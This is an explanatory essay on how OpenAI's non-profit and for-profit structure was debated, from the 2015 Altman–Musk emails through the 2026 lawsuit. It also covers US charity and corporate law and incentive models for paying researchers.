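# Non-profit or for-profit: the debate over how to structure a frontier AI research organisation

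## The 2015 plan for an AI lab and the legal forms open to it

A frontier AI lab builds the most capable general AI models of its day. It needs a great deal of money, and many founders of such labs believe that their product could do enormous good or enormous harm. This makes the choice of legal form awkward. A charity has no owners to enrich, but it cannot raise money by selling shares. A company can, but its shareholders expect a return and usually get a vote.

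People argue most about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in December 2015, and its leaders later put a profit-making company under it. A lawsuit between two of the founders, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, made many of their early emails public. The two men were already discussing the structure before the lab had a name.

### The founders and their rival

In 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a Californian investor in very young start-ups. YC takes in founders in batches, gives them advice and contacts, and buys a small stake in each company. Its standard terms at the time, according to Y Combinator's *The New Deal*, were $120,000 for 7%, with no fees. Most start-ups fail, leaving the stake worthless, but a few grow very large. If one sold for $1 billion, an undiluted 7% would bring in $70 million, though in practice later investment shrinks the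 percentage. YC had backed Dropbox, Reddit and Airbnb, according to The Next Web's *Y Combinator is launching a research lab for moonshot projects* (2015), and Altman (2015), in *YC Continuity*, expected it to fund its 1,000th company that year. Equity (a share of ownership) in YC itself was therefore a small claim on hundreds of start-ups.

Musk ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of Stripe, a payments company. Ilya Sutskever worked at Google on deep learning, which trains layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) called him a "wunderkind" of the field.

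The rival the founders had in mind was DeepMind, a London lab that Google had bought in 2014. Its head, Demis Hassabis, was openly aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people at nearly any intellectual task. Musk thought DeepMind might succeed soon. In an email of February 2016, which OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, he guessed that its chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. The founders feared one company controlling AGI more than they feared AGI itself. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the point of OpenAI was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create one. They gave no evidence in the letter that Hassabis planned to do so.

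### From a "Manhattan Project" to "YC AI"

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should develop it first. He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field. The technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation". The exchange, reproduced from the court record in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, already includes the two sides of the later dispute, public ownership of the technology and private reward for the people who build it.

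A month later, on 24 June, Altman emailed a more detailed plan to create "the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building in Mountain View, California. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and a governance group of five would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Altman suggested Musk, himself, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He did not say who could overrule or replace them. Somebody else would run the team day to day, and Altman thought this person should probably stay off the governance board. The researchers would earn a competitive salary plus YC equity. He expected the equity to ease conflicts of interest because its value would not depend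 on what they built.

Musk answered that night: "Agree on all".

In October, Altman's *YC Research* (2015) announced a non-profit laboratory for work that suits start-ups badly, such as research with a very long horizon or technology that no single company should own. Altman gave $10 million himself and promised a process for handling dangerous technology. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman commits $10M to start Y Combinator research lab* reported that staff would receive a salary and equity in YC, so the pay arrangement from the June email had become YC's public policy for its researchers. Altman said the laboratory would start with one research group, which he expected to announce within a month or two, but he did not name its subject.

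On 20 November Altman sent Musk a plan for "YC AI", a Delaware non-profit. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on its board, which would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to that rule.

By November the plan had changed from the June version. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz were no longer on the list, and three insiders would pick the remaining two directors. Sutskever, who became OpenAI's research director a few weeks later, would help govern the work he was leading, which was close to the overlap Altman had wanted to avoid. But the safety rule was much firmer, giving the board a written veto over release, where the June plan had left the five to settle unclear cases as they arose. Musk replied the same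 day, objecting to the tie with YC and to the structure as a whole.

The founders announced the lab on 11 December under a new name that no longer included YC, but it was still a non-profit. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) named Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. Donors including Musk, Altman, Amazon Web Services and YC Research had committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

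### Who gets a $10 million surplus?

To become a charity, a US lab first incorporates under state law, very often in Delaware even if its offices are in California. It then seeks exemption from federal income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. In the debate over OpenAI, "non-profit" means an organisation that has done both.

A lab that brings in $110 million in a year and spends $100 million on staff and computers has $10 million left. If the lab is a 501(c)(3) charity, the non-distribution rule bars anyone from pocketing that money. The IRS, the US tax authority, states in *Exemption requirements* that no part of the net earnings may "inure to the benefit of any private shareholder or individual". The lab may still have a surplus, and it can save the $10 million, buy more computers or give the money to another charity. It can also pay its staff well, as long as the pay is reasonable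 for the work. If it overpays someone with substantial influence over it, the IRS can tax that person and the managers who agreed to the deal.

A charity's founding documents largely determine who appoints its directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, the members of a corporation without stock elect its governing body unless its documents provide otherwise. Many charities have no members apart from the directors, who then choose their own successors; YC AI was to fill its two outside seats in this way. The directors owe their duties of care and loyalty to the charity and its purpose. If they betray that purpose, the state attorney general is mainly responsible for suing them on the public's behalf. Fellow directors can sometimes sue too, but it is much harder for donors. Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in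 court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), brought such a suit as a donor. He vowed to appeal when the court dismissed his claims, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

Suppose the lab is a C corporation, the standard US company, named after the part of the tax code that covers it. The $10 million is profit, and if all of it is taxable, the company owes $2.1 million at the current federal rate of 21%. The directors may pay the remaining $7.9 million to shareholders as a dividend. Delaware's statute, as published by FindLaw, allows dividends from accumulated surplus or, if there is none, from the net profits of the current or previous year. Within limits, a lab could therefore pay a dividend from one year's profit even after many years of losses.

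The directors may also decide to pay no dividend. Shareholders have no right to one by default, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 170* explains, and fast-growing companies often keep the money. The owners still gain, because a company with more cash is normally worth more and they can sell their shares at the higher price. A promise to reinvest every dollar therefore does not make a company a charity.

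Shareholders also elect the company's directors, normally every year. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director with or without cause. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. A shareholder who thinks the directors have broken those duties can sue, often on the company's behalf, but a member of the public who thinks the lab is reckless cannot sue on that basis.

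A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is also a for-profit company. Its shareholders elect the board in the same way, and the $7.9 million may go to them on the same terms. But the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit stated in the company's founding certificate.

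That duty lets a board put the mission first but puts little pressure on it to do so. Suppose the directors spend $4 million of the surplus on safety tests that will never earn anything back, and an investor who wanted a dividend sues. She will probably lose if the directors informed themselves, had no personal interest in the decision and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". But the same standard would probably protect directors who paid out the whole sum and skipped the extra tests.

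The intended beneficiaries cannot enforce the balance either, because the directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over it. In a private company worth $100 billion, that is a stake of about $2 billion. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its own governing documents require it.

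A subsidiary is a company that another organisation controls, usually by holding most of the votes. It can be a C corporation or a PBC, so the dividend rules already described apply. If a charity owns all of the lab's shares, a dividend of $7.9 million goes entirely to the charity, where the non-distribution rule applies to it. If the charity owns 60% and investors own 40%, with equal rights per share, the charity gets $4.74 million and the investors may keep the other $3.16 million.

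The parent uses its votes to appoint and remove the subsidiary's directors. When it owns the whole company, Delaware courts generally expect those directors to manage it for the parent's benefit. If there are outside shareholders, the directors owe duties to them as well, and those shareholders can sue if the parent benefits itself at their expense. The attorney general still oversees the parent charity, but oversees the subsidiary only indirectly, by holding the charity accountable for how it uses its control.

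A company can also separate voting rights from rights to profit. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* lets it issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights. A charity could keep the power to appoint every director while investors take most of the profit, or it could own a large share of the profit without having any control.

A controlling non-profit is a charity that can appoint and remove the company's directors. A parallel non-profit, the kind Musk suggested in his November reply, exists alongside the company but lacks that power. It may receive donations from the company, or dividends if it holds shares, but in our example it gets the $7.9 million only if a board it did not choose decides to pay.

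### OpenAI's changes of structure, 2015 to 2026

- December 2015: The founders launch OpenAI as a non-profit.
- September 2017: Talks about a for-profit collapse, over Musk's demand for control by OpenAI's account.
- March 2019: OpenAI (2019) announces a company with capped returns for investors, under the non-profit's control.
- November 2023: The non-profit's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
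- October 2025: OpenAI turns its for-profit arm into a PBC with ordinary shares, a change known as the recapitalisation.
- May 2026: Musk loses at trial for suing too late; the jury did not rule on the merits, Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

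## Musk's objections of November 2015 and what became of them

In December 2024, OpenAI published in full Musk's four-sentence reply to the "YC AI" plan. Musk thought the lab should be "independent from (but supported by) YC, not what sounds like a subsidiary". He also wrote that the structure did not seem optimal, in particular because YC stock on top of a salary from the non-profit "muddies the alignment of incentives". He suggested an alternative: "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit."

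Musk sent this less than two hours after Altman's message, and little of it answers Altman's question. Altman had described the board and its veto over dangerous releases, and asked whether that worked for Musk "at a high level". Musk didn't comment on the board or the veto. This is a little odd, because in October he had told Altman that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of the trial exhibits. Altman had not mentioned pay on 20 November, so Musk was presumably thinking of the June plan, or of the documents in the subject line, "AI docs".

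In June Musk had agreed to both a foundation and YC equity. By November he objected to both, but he did not say whether he had changed his mind or was only now considering them carefully.

Musk's three complaints had different outcomes. The other founders removed YC from the lab's name, but YC remained involved in its affairs. They also kept open the possibility of giving staff YC stock. The idea of a C corporation disappeared within days, and Musk himself seems to have dropped it.

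### The tie to Y Combinator

The arrangement in Altman's message would not have made the lab a legal subsidiary of YC, because YC could not hold shares in a non-profit and Altman was the only one of the three named directors who worked for YC. Musk objected that the lab *sounded* like a subsidiary, so at least part of his concern was how it would come across.

He did not say who would get the wrong idea, or what harm it would do. The natural guess is that he thought the name would mislead people. A researcher might think she was joining an investment firm's in-house lab, a donor might wonder why YC needed donations, and the public might assume that YC would own the results. This is an inference, best tested against an exchange two days later.

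On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. He hoped the lab could "enter the field as a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. He also thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk replied that the draft sounded good, "assuming adjustments for neutrality vs being YC-centric". He wanted it to appeal more to the general public, because he saw a lot of value in having the public "root for us to succeed", and he suggested a longer version for recruits.

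This supports part of the guess. Musk cared how the lab looked to recruits and the public, and he thought a YC label would make it look partisan. But that is a weaker worry than deception, and neither man mentioned donors.

Musk may also have had a reason unrelated to appearances. He was about to become one of the lab's largest funders, and large funders often dislike seeing someone else's firm in charge. According to OpenAI's counterclaims against him (OpenAI, 2025), Musk said after meeting the prospective team that he wanted to be more involved, provided the lab did not operate "under the auspices of" YC, and the other three agreed. That condition concerns who runs the lab as well as what people call it. Still, OpenAI's lawyers wrote this almost ten years later about a man who was suing their client, and they may have chosen the phrase carefully.

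The name was easy to change. Musk suggested "Freemind", which he thought conveyed digital intelligence "freely available to all", in contrast to DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman preferred "Axon", or something related to Alan Turing. But in the same exchange, according to The Verge's summary, Altman proposed that the lab share a building with YC and use YC's lawyers to get started.

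YC also handled some of the money. A new charity often has to wait for its tax exemption, and donors may not be able to deduct their gifts until it arrives. The usual solution is a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts the gifts and passes them on as grants. YC's charity, YC Org, did this for OpenAI. When Musk began donating in 2016, OpenAI told him to give through YC Org, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of January 2026. Before he donated, YC Org assured him that it would be able to grant the funds to OpenAI. Once OpenAI had its own exemption, Musk switched to donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gives money to a charity and takes the tax deduction at once, but can then only advise on where the money goes.

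Musk had asked for a lab that YC supported without owning, and fiscal sponsorship arguably fits that description. But a sponsor must have real control over the money for gifts to be tax-deductible. For a time, then, YC's charity had the legal right to decide what happened to gifts that Musk meant for OpenAI. The judge noted, though, that neither side had pointed to a case in which YC or the funds failed to pass on his money as directed.

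The indirect route of Musk's donations mattered much more in court. In an October 2025 motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had never made a cash donation to OpenAI. It said he had given to YC Org and the two funds, which had then given to OpenAI, and so he had lost the legal interest he needed to sue over a charitable trust. If the judge had accepted this argument, a tie to YC of the kind Musk disliked in 2015 would have helped defeat his central claim. She denied the motion and sent the case to trial.

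Distancing the lab from YC also brought it closer to Musk. In the exchange about names, he offered it "insane amounts of real world sensor data" from Tesla. On 21 November, the day after Musk's reply, Sutskever texted Brockman about him: "since he'll be bankrolling it it'll be hard to stop it" (Defence Exhibit 508 in the trial record). Musk still presented the lab as separate from Tesla in public dealings. In April 2016, when he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for an early unit of a new supercomputer, he stressed that OpenAI was "unaffiliated with Tesla".

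A year later Musk was less strict about the lab's independence, if his opponents are right. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he asked the lab in early 2017 to send a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving software, and four people, including Sutskever and Brockman, spent significant time on it. OpenAI was arguing its own side when it concluded that he "never truly treated OpenAI as an independent non-profit". But if the episode happened as described, Tesla was getting free work from a charity, a more serious breach of independence than having YC in the name.

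### Pay

Brockman sent Musk the draft announcement and the lab's offer letter, which promised researchers a salary of $175,000. Musk asked for one change, which was to make a vesting cash bonus the default. Staff would earn the bonus by staying for a set time and could convert it into YC stock or potentially SpaceX stock.

The cash option met the objection Musk had raised two days before, but only for researchers who took it. Those who chose YC stock would still draw a salary from a charity while holding shares in an investment firm. Musk had also added his own company, SpaceX, to the options. He told Altman, "I can pretty much do what I want on the SpaceX side", because SpaceX was private.

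This is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that outside stock spoils incentives. Perhaps Musk disliked YC stock in particular, or objected only to making it a standard part of the offer. Or he may have decided that the point was not worth arguing over while Google and Facebook were bidding for the same people. He never explained what he meant by "muddies", and Brockman's offers of early 2016 still let staff take their bonus in YC or SpaceX stock.

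### From a C corporation to a "pure play" charity

Musk also did not say who would own or control the C corporation he proposed, what the non-profit would do, or how money would pass between the two. Apart from the remark about pay, he did not explain why a company would be better.

Soon afterwards Musk proposed nearly the opposite in an email to Altman, which became Exhibit 12 at the trial. He suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3" with a "crystal clear focus" on bringing about strong AI and distributing it widely. A pure play is an organisation that does only one thing. Musk wrote that the lab should still try to earn more than it spent at some point, but that any surplus "would just flow to cash reserves", in keeping with the non-distribution rule.

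The order of the two emails determines whether Musk moved from favouring a charity to favouring a company, or the reverse. The Verge dated Exhibit 12 only to November 2015, but its contents place it on or very near 22 November. Musk opened by mentioning a "great call with Greg", and Brockman wrote to him on the evening of the 22nd to follow up on a phone call earlier that day. Brockman asked for name ideas in that message, and Musk suggested "Freemind" in Exhibit 12. "Freemind" is also discussed in Defence Exhibit 509, a thread of 22 to 24 November. The pay terms also match, with a cash bonus that staff could convert into YC or SpaceX stock.

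This evidence is less conclusive than a date stamp. But an earlier date would be strange, because Altman would then have sent Musk a plan for "YC AI" just after Musk asked him for an independent lab. Musk most likely proposed a C corporation on 20 November and a charity about two days later.

Why he switched is unclear. In between he had spoken to Brockman and met some of the recruits, and he was "super impressed with everyone so far". He had also decided to be openly involved. If he really believed that AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat", he wrote, "then action should follow belief". But his enthusiasm for the team does little to explain why he changed his mind about the legal form. He may have conceded that point after getting his way on independence.

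Musk promised to help fund the new plan. In an email on 22 November, he told Brockman and Altman that the $100 million they had in mind would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He said they should announce $1 billion and that he would cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI published part of the email in 2024 and said it had eventually received less than $45 million from him.

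On 8 December, the day OpenAI was incorporated, Musk sent Altman a draft opening for the launch announcement. He wrote that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, "but we believe the goal and the structure are right". Eighteen days earlier he had called the structure less than optimal. Musk said that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, so the draft is not reliable evidence of his private view. It does show that he was willing to promote the non-profit structure to people who would give up higher pay to join.

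Musk's doubts returned in December 2016, when he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that he feared OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. He added that making OpenAI a non-profit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because the "sense of urgency is not as high" (Exhibit 559).

OpenAI could cite Musk's "in hindsight" remark as a second occasion on which he questioned the non-profit form, but his complaint had changed. In 2015 he had worried that the pay would confuse people's incentives, whereas now he thought that a charity's staff did not hurry enough. "In hindsight" also suggests that the choice had seemed reasonable to him when the founders made it. That reading fits a note Brockman wrote in July 2017 after a meeting with Musk, which reported that Musk had called the non-profit "def the right one early on", though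 it "may not be the right one now". The note is second-hand, but Brockman wrote it the same day and had no obvious reason to invent the first half.

The idea of a C corporation with a parallel non-profit came up again in September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit. This time Sutskever raised it, according to call notes that OpenAI published. He found it "less appealing" because the company would not be "beholden" to the mission, and said he would prefer a new entity that was. Musk agreed that this sounded better but still wanted the non-profit to exist "in some form".

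### How each side uses the email

In its 2024 post, OpenAI placed the email under a heading that said the lab "started as a nonprofit, which Elon questioned". OpenAI argued that Musk cannot have been deceived about a move towards profit that he had recommended before the lab existed. It repeated this argument in its 2025 counterclaims.

OpenAI's lawyers and publicists both shortened the email in a way that helps OpenAI. They quoted the sentence in which Musk called the structure less than optimal and the one about a C corporation, but left out the sentence in between, about YC stock and the non-profit salary. The 2024 post does print the whole email further down. The omitted sentence begins "In particular", so it gives Musk's reason for disliking the structure. He was criticising a specific arrangement, a charity whose staff would hold an investment firm's stock, but the shortened version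 makes him seem to reject non-profits in general.

Despite the cut, OpenAI is entitled to say that Musk questioned the organisation's form. If pay had been his only concern, he could have proposed different pay, as he did on 22 November, but he proposed a different kind of organisation instead. OpenAI goes too far only if it implies that he questioned the form consistently, because he had agreed to a foundation in June and he proposed a charity within days of proposing a company.

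Musk's side points first to what he did after raising his objections. He helped to define a charity, co-chaired it and gave it about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for its rent. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation stated that it was not organised for "the private gain of any person". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026), Musk conceded at trial that he had no contract governing his gifts. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he testified. "What more do you need to know?" He said he had relied on the founding mission and the corporate charter.

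Musk's lawyers also trimmed their quotations, telling the court that in 2017 he had insisted OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the fuller notes that OpenAI published, he asked how to "transition from non-profit to something" that was essentially philanthropic and also "B-corp or C-corp or something". The judge nevertheless repeated the shorter phrase in her order.

Some outside readers have been just as selective. Rich Stanton, in PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*, concluded that Musk was "dead-set on the not-for-profit status". But Stanton skipped from the emails of October 2015 to those of December, leaving out the one in which Musk proposed a company, and he did not discuss Exhibit 559.

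The email of 20 November refutes the "dead-set" version. Musk wrote it at the time, before any lawsuit was in prospect, and it shows that he knew the founders could choose the organisation's legal form and that he leaned towards a company. His wording ("I think", "doesn't seem", "Probably") suggests that he leaned only slightly.

Musk's objections of November 2015 are much weaker evidence that he consented to what OpenAI did later. Someone can argue for a company, lose the argument or change his mind, and then give to a charity because it is one. The charity's obligations to him depend on its charter and on what its leaders told him when he gave, and little on what he preferred before it existed. Exhibit 12 shows what he wanted that week, but by the same reasoning it does not prove that he gave on condition that OpenAI stay a charity for ever.

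In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, and called the question of whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust a "toss-up". She wrote that emails about the founders' altruistic aims and later reassurances from Altman and Brockman were "highly suggestive", but not enough by themselves to show that Musk was likely to win, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). It would be strange to hold OpenAI to a lower standard by letting its answer rest on weaker evidence, four sentences Musk wrote before the lab had a name.

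The trial did not settle the matter. The jurors deliberated for only two hours, OPB reported, and went no further than the time limit.

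## How equity beside a charity's salary can obscure motives

Altman's June 2015 plan offered researchers YC stock to limit conflicts of interest, since their upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build". A researcher who owns part of a lab gets richer when the lab releases a successful product, so she has a motive to believe the product is safe. If she owns part of YC instead, her wealth depends on hundreds of start-ups, and a release from her own lab should barely affect it.

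Five months later Musk complained that the same stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". The phrase could describe at least three problems that call for different remedies.

### What "muddies" might mean

Musk may have been worried about divided loyalties. A researcher with YC stock has a financial interest in a firm that does not employ her. She might give YC's start-ups early access to a new system, or argue against publishing a tool that would put several of them out of business. If this was his worry, the problem should be worst where YC's interests conflict with the lab's, and a cash bonus instead of stock would solve it.

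A researcher would make little money from such favours. Suppose she holds 0.12% of YC, about what one year's bonus would buy in 2016, and helps a start-up add $100 million to its value. If YC owns 7% of the start-up, her share of the gain is $8,400, which few people would risk their job for.

Gratitude to the person who gave them equity may influence employees more than a small stake in a portfolio does. In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a stake in Altman's family office, the firm that manages his private wealth. The stake was worth $10 million at the time, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, warned Musk that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam", and Musk forwarded the warning to Brockman with two question marks. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’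 OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that he had donated $3.75 million to the non-profit and then given early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. If those interests included the YC stock, the researchers owed part of their potential gains to one of the directors who oversaw them.

A different complaint would be that the stock gave nobody a stake in the lab's success. People in start-ups usually say incentives are aligned when investors, founders and staff all own shares in the same company. By that standard, the feature Altman used as a selling point was a flaw, because researchers would earn as much from YC stock if the lab failed. One would then expect them to work less urgently and to leave for places where they could own part of what they made. Paying them cash instead would not help, because the remedy is shares in the lab itself, which a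 charity cannot issue.

Or Musk may have meant that nobody could tell why people had joined. A researcher who leaves Google for a charity's salary gives her colleagues some evidence that she cares about the mission. If the charity adds a stake that could make her rich, that evidence gets weaker, even if she would have come without the stake. She may behave no differently, but people who have to judge her motives, such as a director deciding whom to trust with a dangerous system, will find it harder. This problem should grow with the size of the stake. The lab can address it by dropping the equity or, like an ordinary company, by not presenting the job as a sacrifice.

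Musk's suggestion of a C corporation fits best with the complaint about a missing stake, since a company could have given researchers shares in the lab. His December 2016 remark about the lack of urgency also fits best with that complaint. His request for a cash bonus fits better with divided loyalties, though his offer of SpaceX stock does not. The missing stake is the most likely meaning, though he may not have had anything so precise in mind. His emails contain little evidence that he was worried about judging people's motives, but a decade later his lawyers were arguing about motives when they accused Altman and Brockman of wanting to enrich themselves.

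### The offers of February 2016

On 21 February 2016 Brockman emailed Musk and Altman a summary of what OpenAI was offering, along with the rival pay he knew about.

| Employer | Pay per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, founding team | $275,000 salary, plus 0.25% of YC |
| OpenAI, new staff | $175,000 salary, plus a $125,000 bonus in cash or in YC or SpaceX stock |
| DeepMind, one offer | $250,000 in total |
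| Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock |
| Google, one leading researcher | $165,000 in cash, plus $600,000 in stock |
| Facebook, one employee | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Facebook, one verbal offer | about $1.25 million |

Members of the founding team could also switch permanently to the $125,000 bonus. Brockman did not make clear whether their 0.25% of YC was a single grant or an annual one.

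Brockman valued the YC option by assuming that staff would have to wait eight years to sell the stock, and he discounted its value by 20% for each year. That leaves 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of the eventual sale price. A $125,000 bonus paid immediately is therefore equivalent to $125,000 / 0.168, or about $745,000, in eight years, which he rounded to $750,000. He put this at 12 basis points (0.12%) of YC. For 0.12% to be worth $745,000, all of YC would have to be worth about $620 million in 2024.

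Taking 20% off for each year is equivalent to assuming that the stock grows by 25% a year, from $125,000 to $745,000. At 20% annual growth, it would reach only about $537,000. Brockman conceded that the future figure "sounds a lot more impressive", though it was hard to value exactly.

Someone who knew only that a recruit had joined a charity could not have told whether she was making a large financial sacrifice, a small one or none. A recruit who took the cash bonus earned $300,000, less than half of what the Google researcher was getting. That was still $50,000 more than the DeepMind offer, although the man who received that offer thought he could negotiate it up to $300,000. A recruit who took the stock, trusted Brockman's forecast and wanted a return of 10% a year would value her $745,000 at about $348,000 today, so by her own reckoning she was earning $523,000.

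The founders mixed appeals to the mission with appeals to money. On 11 December 2015, hours before the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the recruits were "all motivated by the mission" but that a raise would be a good signal that the lab would look after them. The next day the lab raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each member to promise personally to ignore counteroffers. This may have been kindness to people who would have stayed anyway, or a sign that the founders doubted they would. When Brockman asked in February whether to hold firm on pay, Musk told him to go higher: "Whatever it takes to bring on ace talent is fine by me."

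### A profitable but risky release

An example helps test Altman's argument for YC stock. Suppose a lab can release a system that has a 90% chance of adding $1 billion to the lab's value and a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $20 billion of damage. The lab would bear $2 billion of that damage, through compensation and lost business, and the public would bear the rest. On average, the lab would gain $700 million from the release. The world as a whole would lose $1.1 billion, if the release had no benefits beyond the lab's own gain.

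A researcher who is paid only a salary gains nothing extra from the release, and neither does one who also owns 0.12% of YC, if YC owns none of the lab. But a researcher who owns 0.12% of the lab gains $840,000 on average by supporting a release that the public should want her to oppose. Altman was right on this point, and a C corporation that paid its staff in its own shares would have made the conflict worse.

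OpenAI's bonus scheme lost some of that advantage because the bonus depended on a performance review. The review could set it anywhere from zero to well over 100% of the $125,000, and Brockman planned to set it higher for strong performers. If a manager doubled a researcher's bonus because her system had been a hit, the researcher gained an extra $125,000 from the release, in cash or in YC stock. Her work could therefore affect how many shares she received, though not their later price.

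YC also acquired a stake in OpenAI. Altman confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest through YC, Bloomberg reported. YC presumably got its shares in 2019 or later, because the charity had no shares to sell. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, put the stake at about 0.6%, worth over $5 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. He got the percentage from a single unnamed source who knows several OpenAI investors, so it may be wrong.

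If it is right, 0.12% of YC would include about $6 million worth of OpenAI, roughly eight times what Brockman had expected the whole holding to fetch. A release that raised OpenAI's value by a tenth would then make the researcher about $600,000 richer. These figures assume that later investors did not dilute her stock and that it carries a claim on YC's OpenAI shares, neither of which is known. Altman chose YC stock because it was unrelated to the lab, but its value could have come to depend heavily on OpenAI without any change to the researcher's contract. The lab could have prevented this by barring YC from investing, or by buying back the stock first.

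### Paying for what is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why an employer might avoid strong incentives even when workers respond to them. In their model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. She receives a fixed wage plus a rate for each measured result. If how tired she gets depends only on her total effort, and not on how she divides it, she responds to a higher rate for one task by putting less effort into the others.

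Their example is a school that pays teachers according to test scores. Critics fear that teachers will neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill what the tests cover. The harder it is to measure the neglected task, the weaker the incentive for the measured one should be. A fixed wage can even be the best contract if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

An AI lab has the same difficulty. A manager can see a benchmark score or a rise in revenue much more easily than whether someone was careful enough, because an accident that never happened leaves no trace. Staff who own shares in the lab gain from whatever raises the share price, so they would tend to put less effort into caution, which is a good argument for flat pay.

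It is a poor argument for YC stock, however. In the model, the joint gain to employer and worker is

benefit of the work − cost of the effort − ½ × *r* × variance of pay

where *r* is the worker's aversion to risk. Stock whose price does not depend on her work makes her pay more variable and leaves her effort unchanged. Cash of equal value would have the same effect on her work with none of the risk, so Musk had a point in wanting cash as the default. Altman's version makes sense if the lab got the stock for nothing, or if recruits enjoyed the chance of a start-up fortune more than its average value would justify.

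Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should restrict outside work most severely when an employee's main job is hard to measure and reward. A salesperson on commission has a reason to get back to selling that one on a fixed wage lacks. A lab with flat pay would therefore need strict rules against helping YC's start-ups on the side, especially if its staff owned YC stock.

They also show that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another, with weak ones. Musk's alternative, a company that builds products beside a charity that studies safety, would follow that pattern as long as the two kinds of work can be separated. They cannot be separated if the engineer who built a system is the person best placed to notice its dangers.

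### Staff who already care

Many of OpenAI's recruits presumably cared about its mission. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), worked out how an employer should pay such people. In their model, a project either succeeds or fails, and the worker's effort sets the probability of success. Success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, on top of any bonus *b*, because she believes in the cause. She chooses an effort of *b* + θ. If she has no good alternative, the employer's best bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if she cares at least as much as the employer does.

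Let π be 0.5. A worker who does not care about the cause gets a bonus of 0.25, and the project succeeds 25% of the time. For a worker with θ of 0.4, the bonus falls to 0.05 and the success rate rises to 45%. The employer therefore has a strong reason to look for people who share the mission.

When a worker has rival offers, the employer has to match what she could get elsewhere, less a discount for her motivation. Suppose that, ignoring fixed wages, her alternatives are good enough that *b* + θ must reach 0.6. The motivated worker's bonus then rises from 0.05 to 0.2. An unmotivated worker would need a bonus of 0.6, which is more than success is worth to the employer, so the employer cannot afford to hire him.

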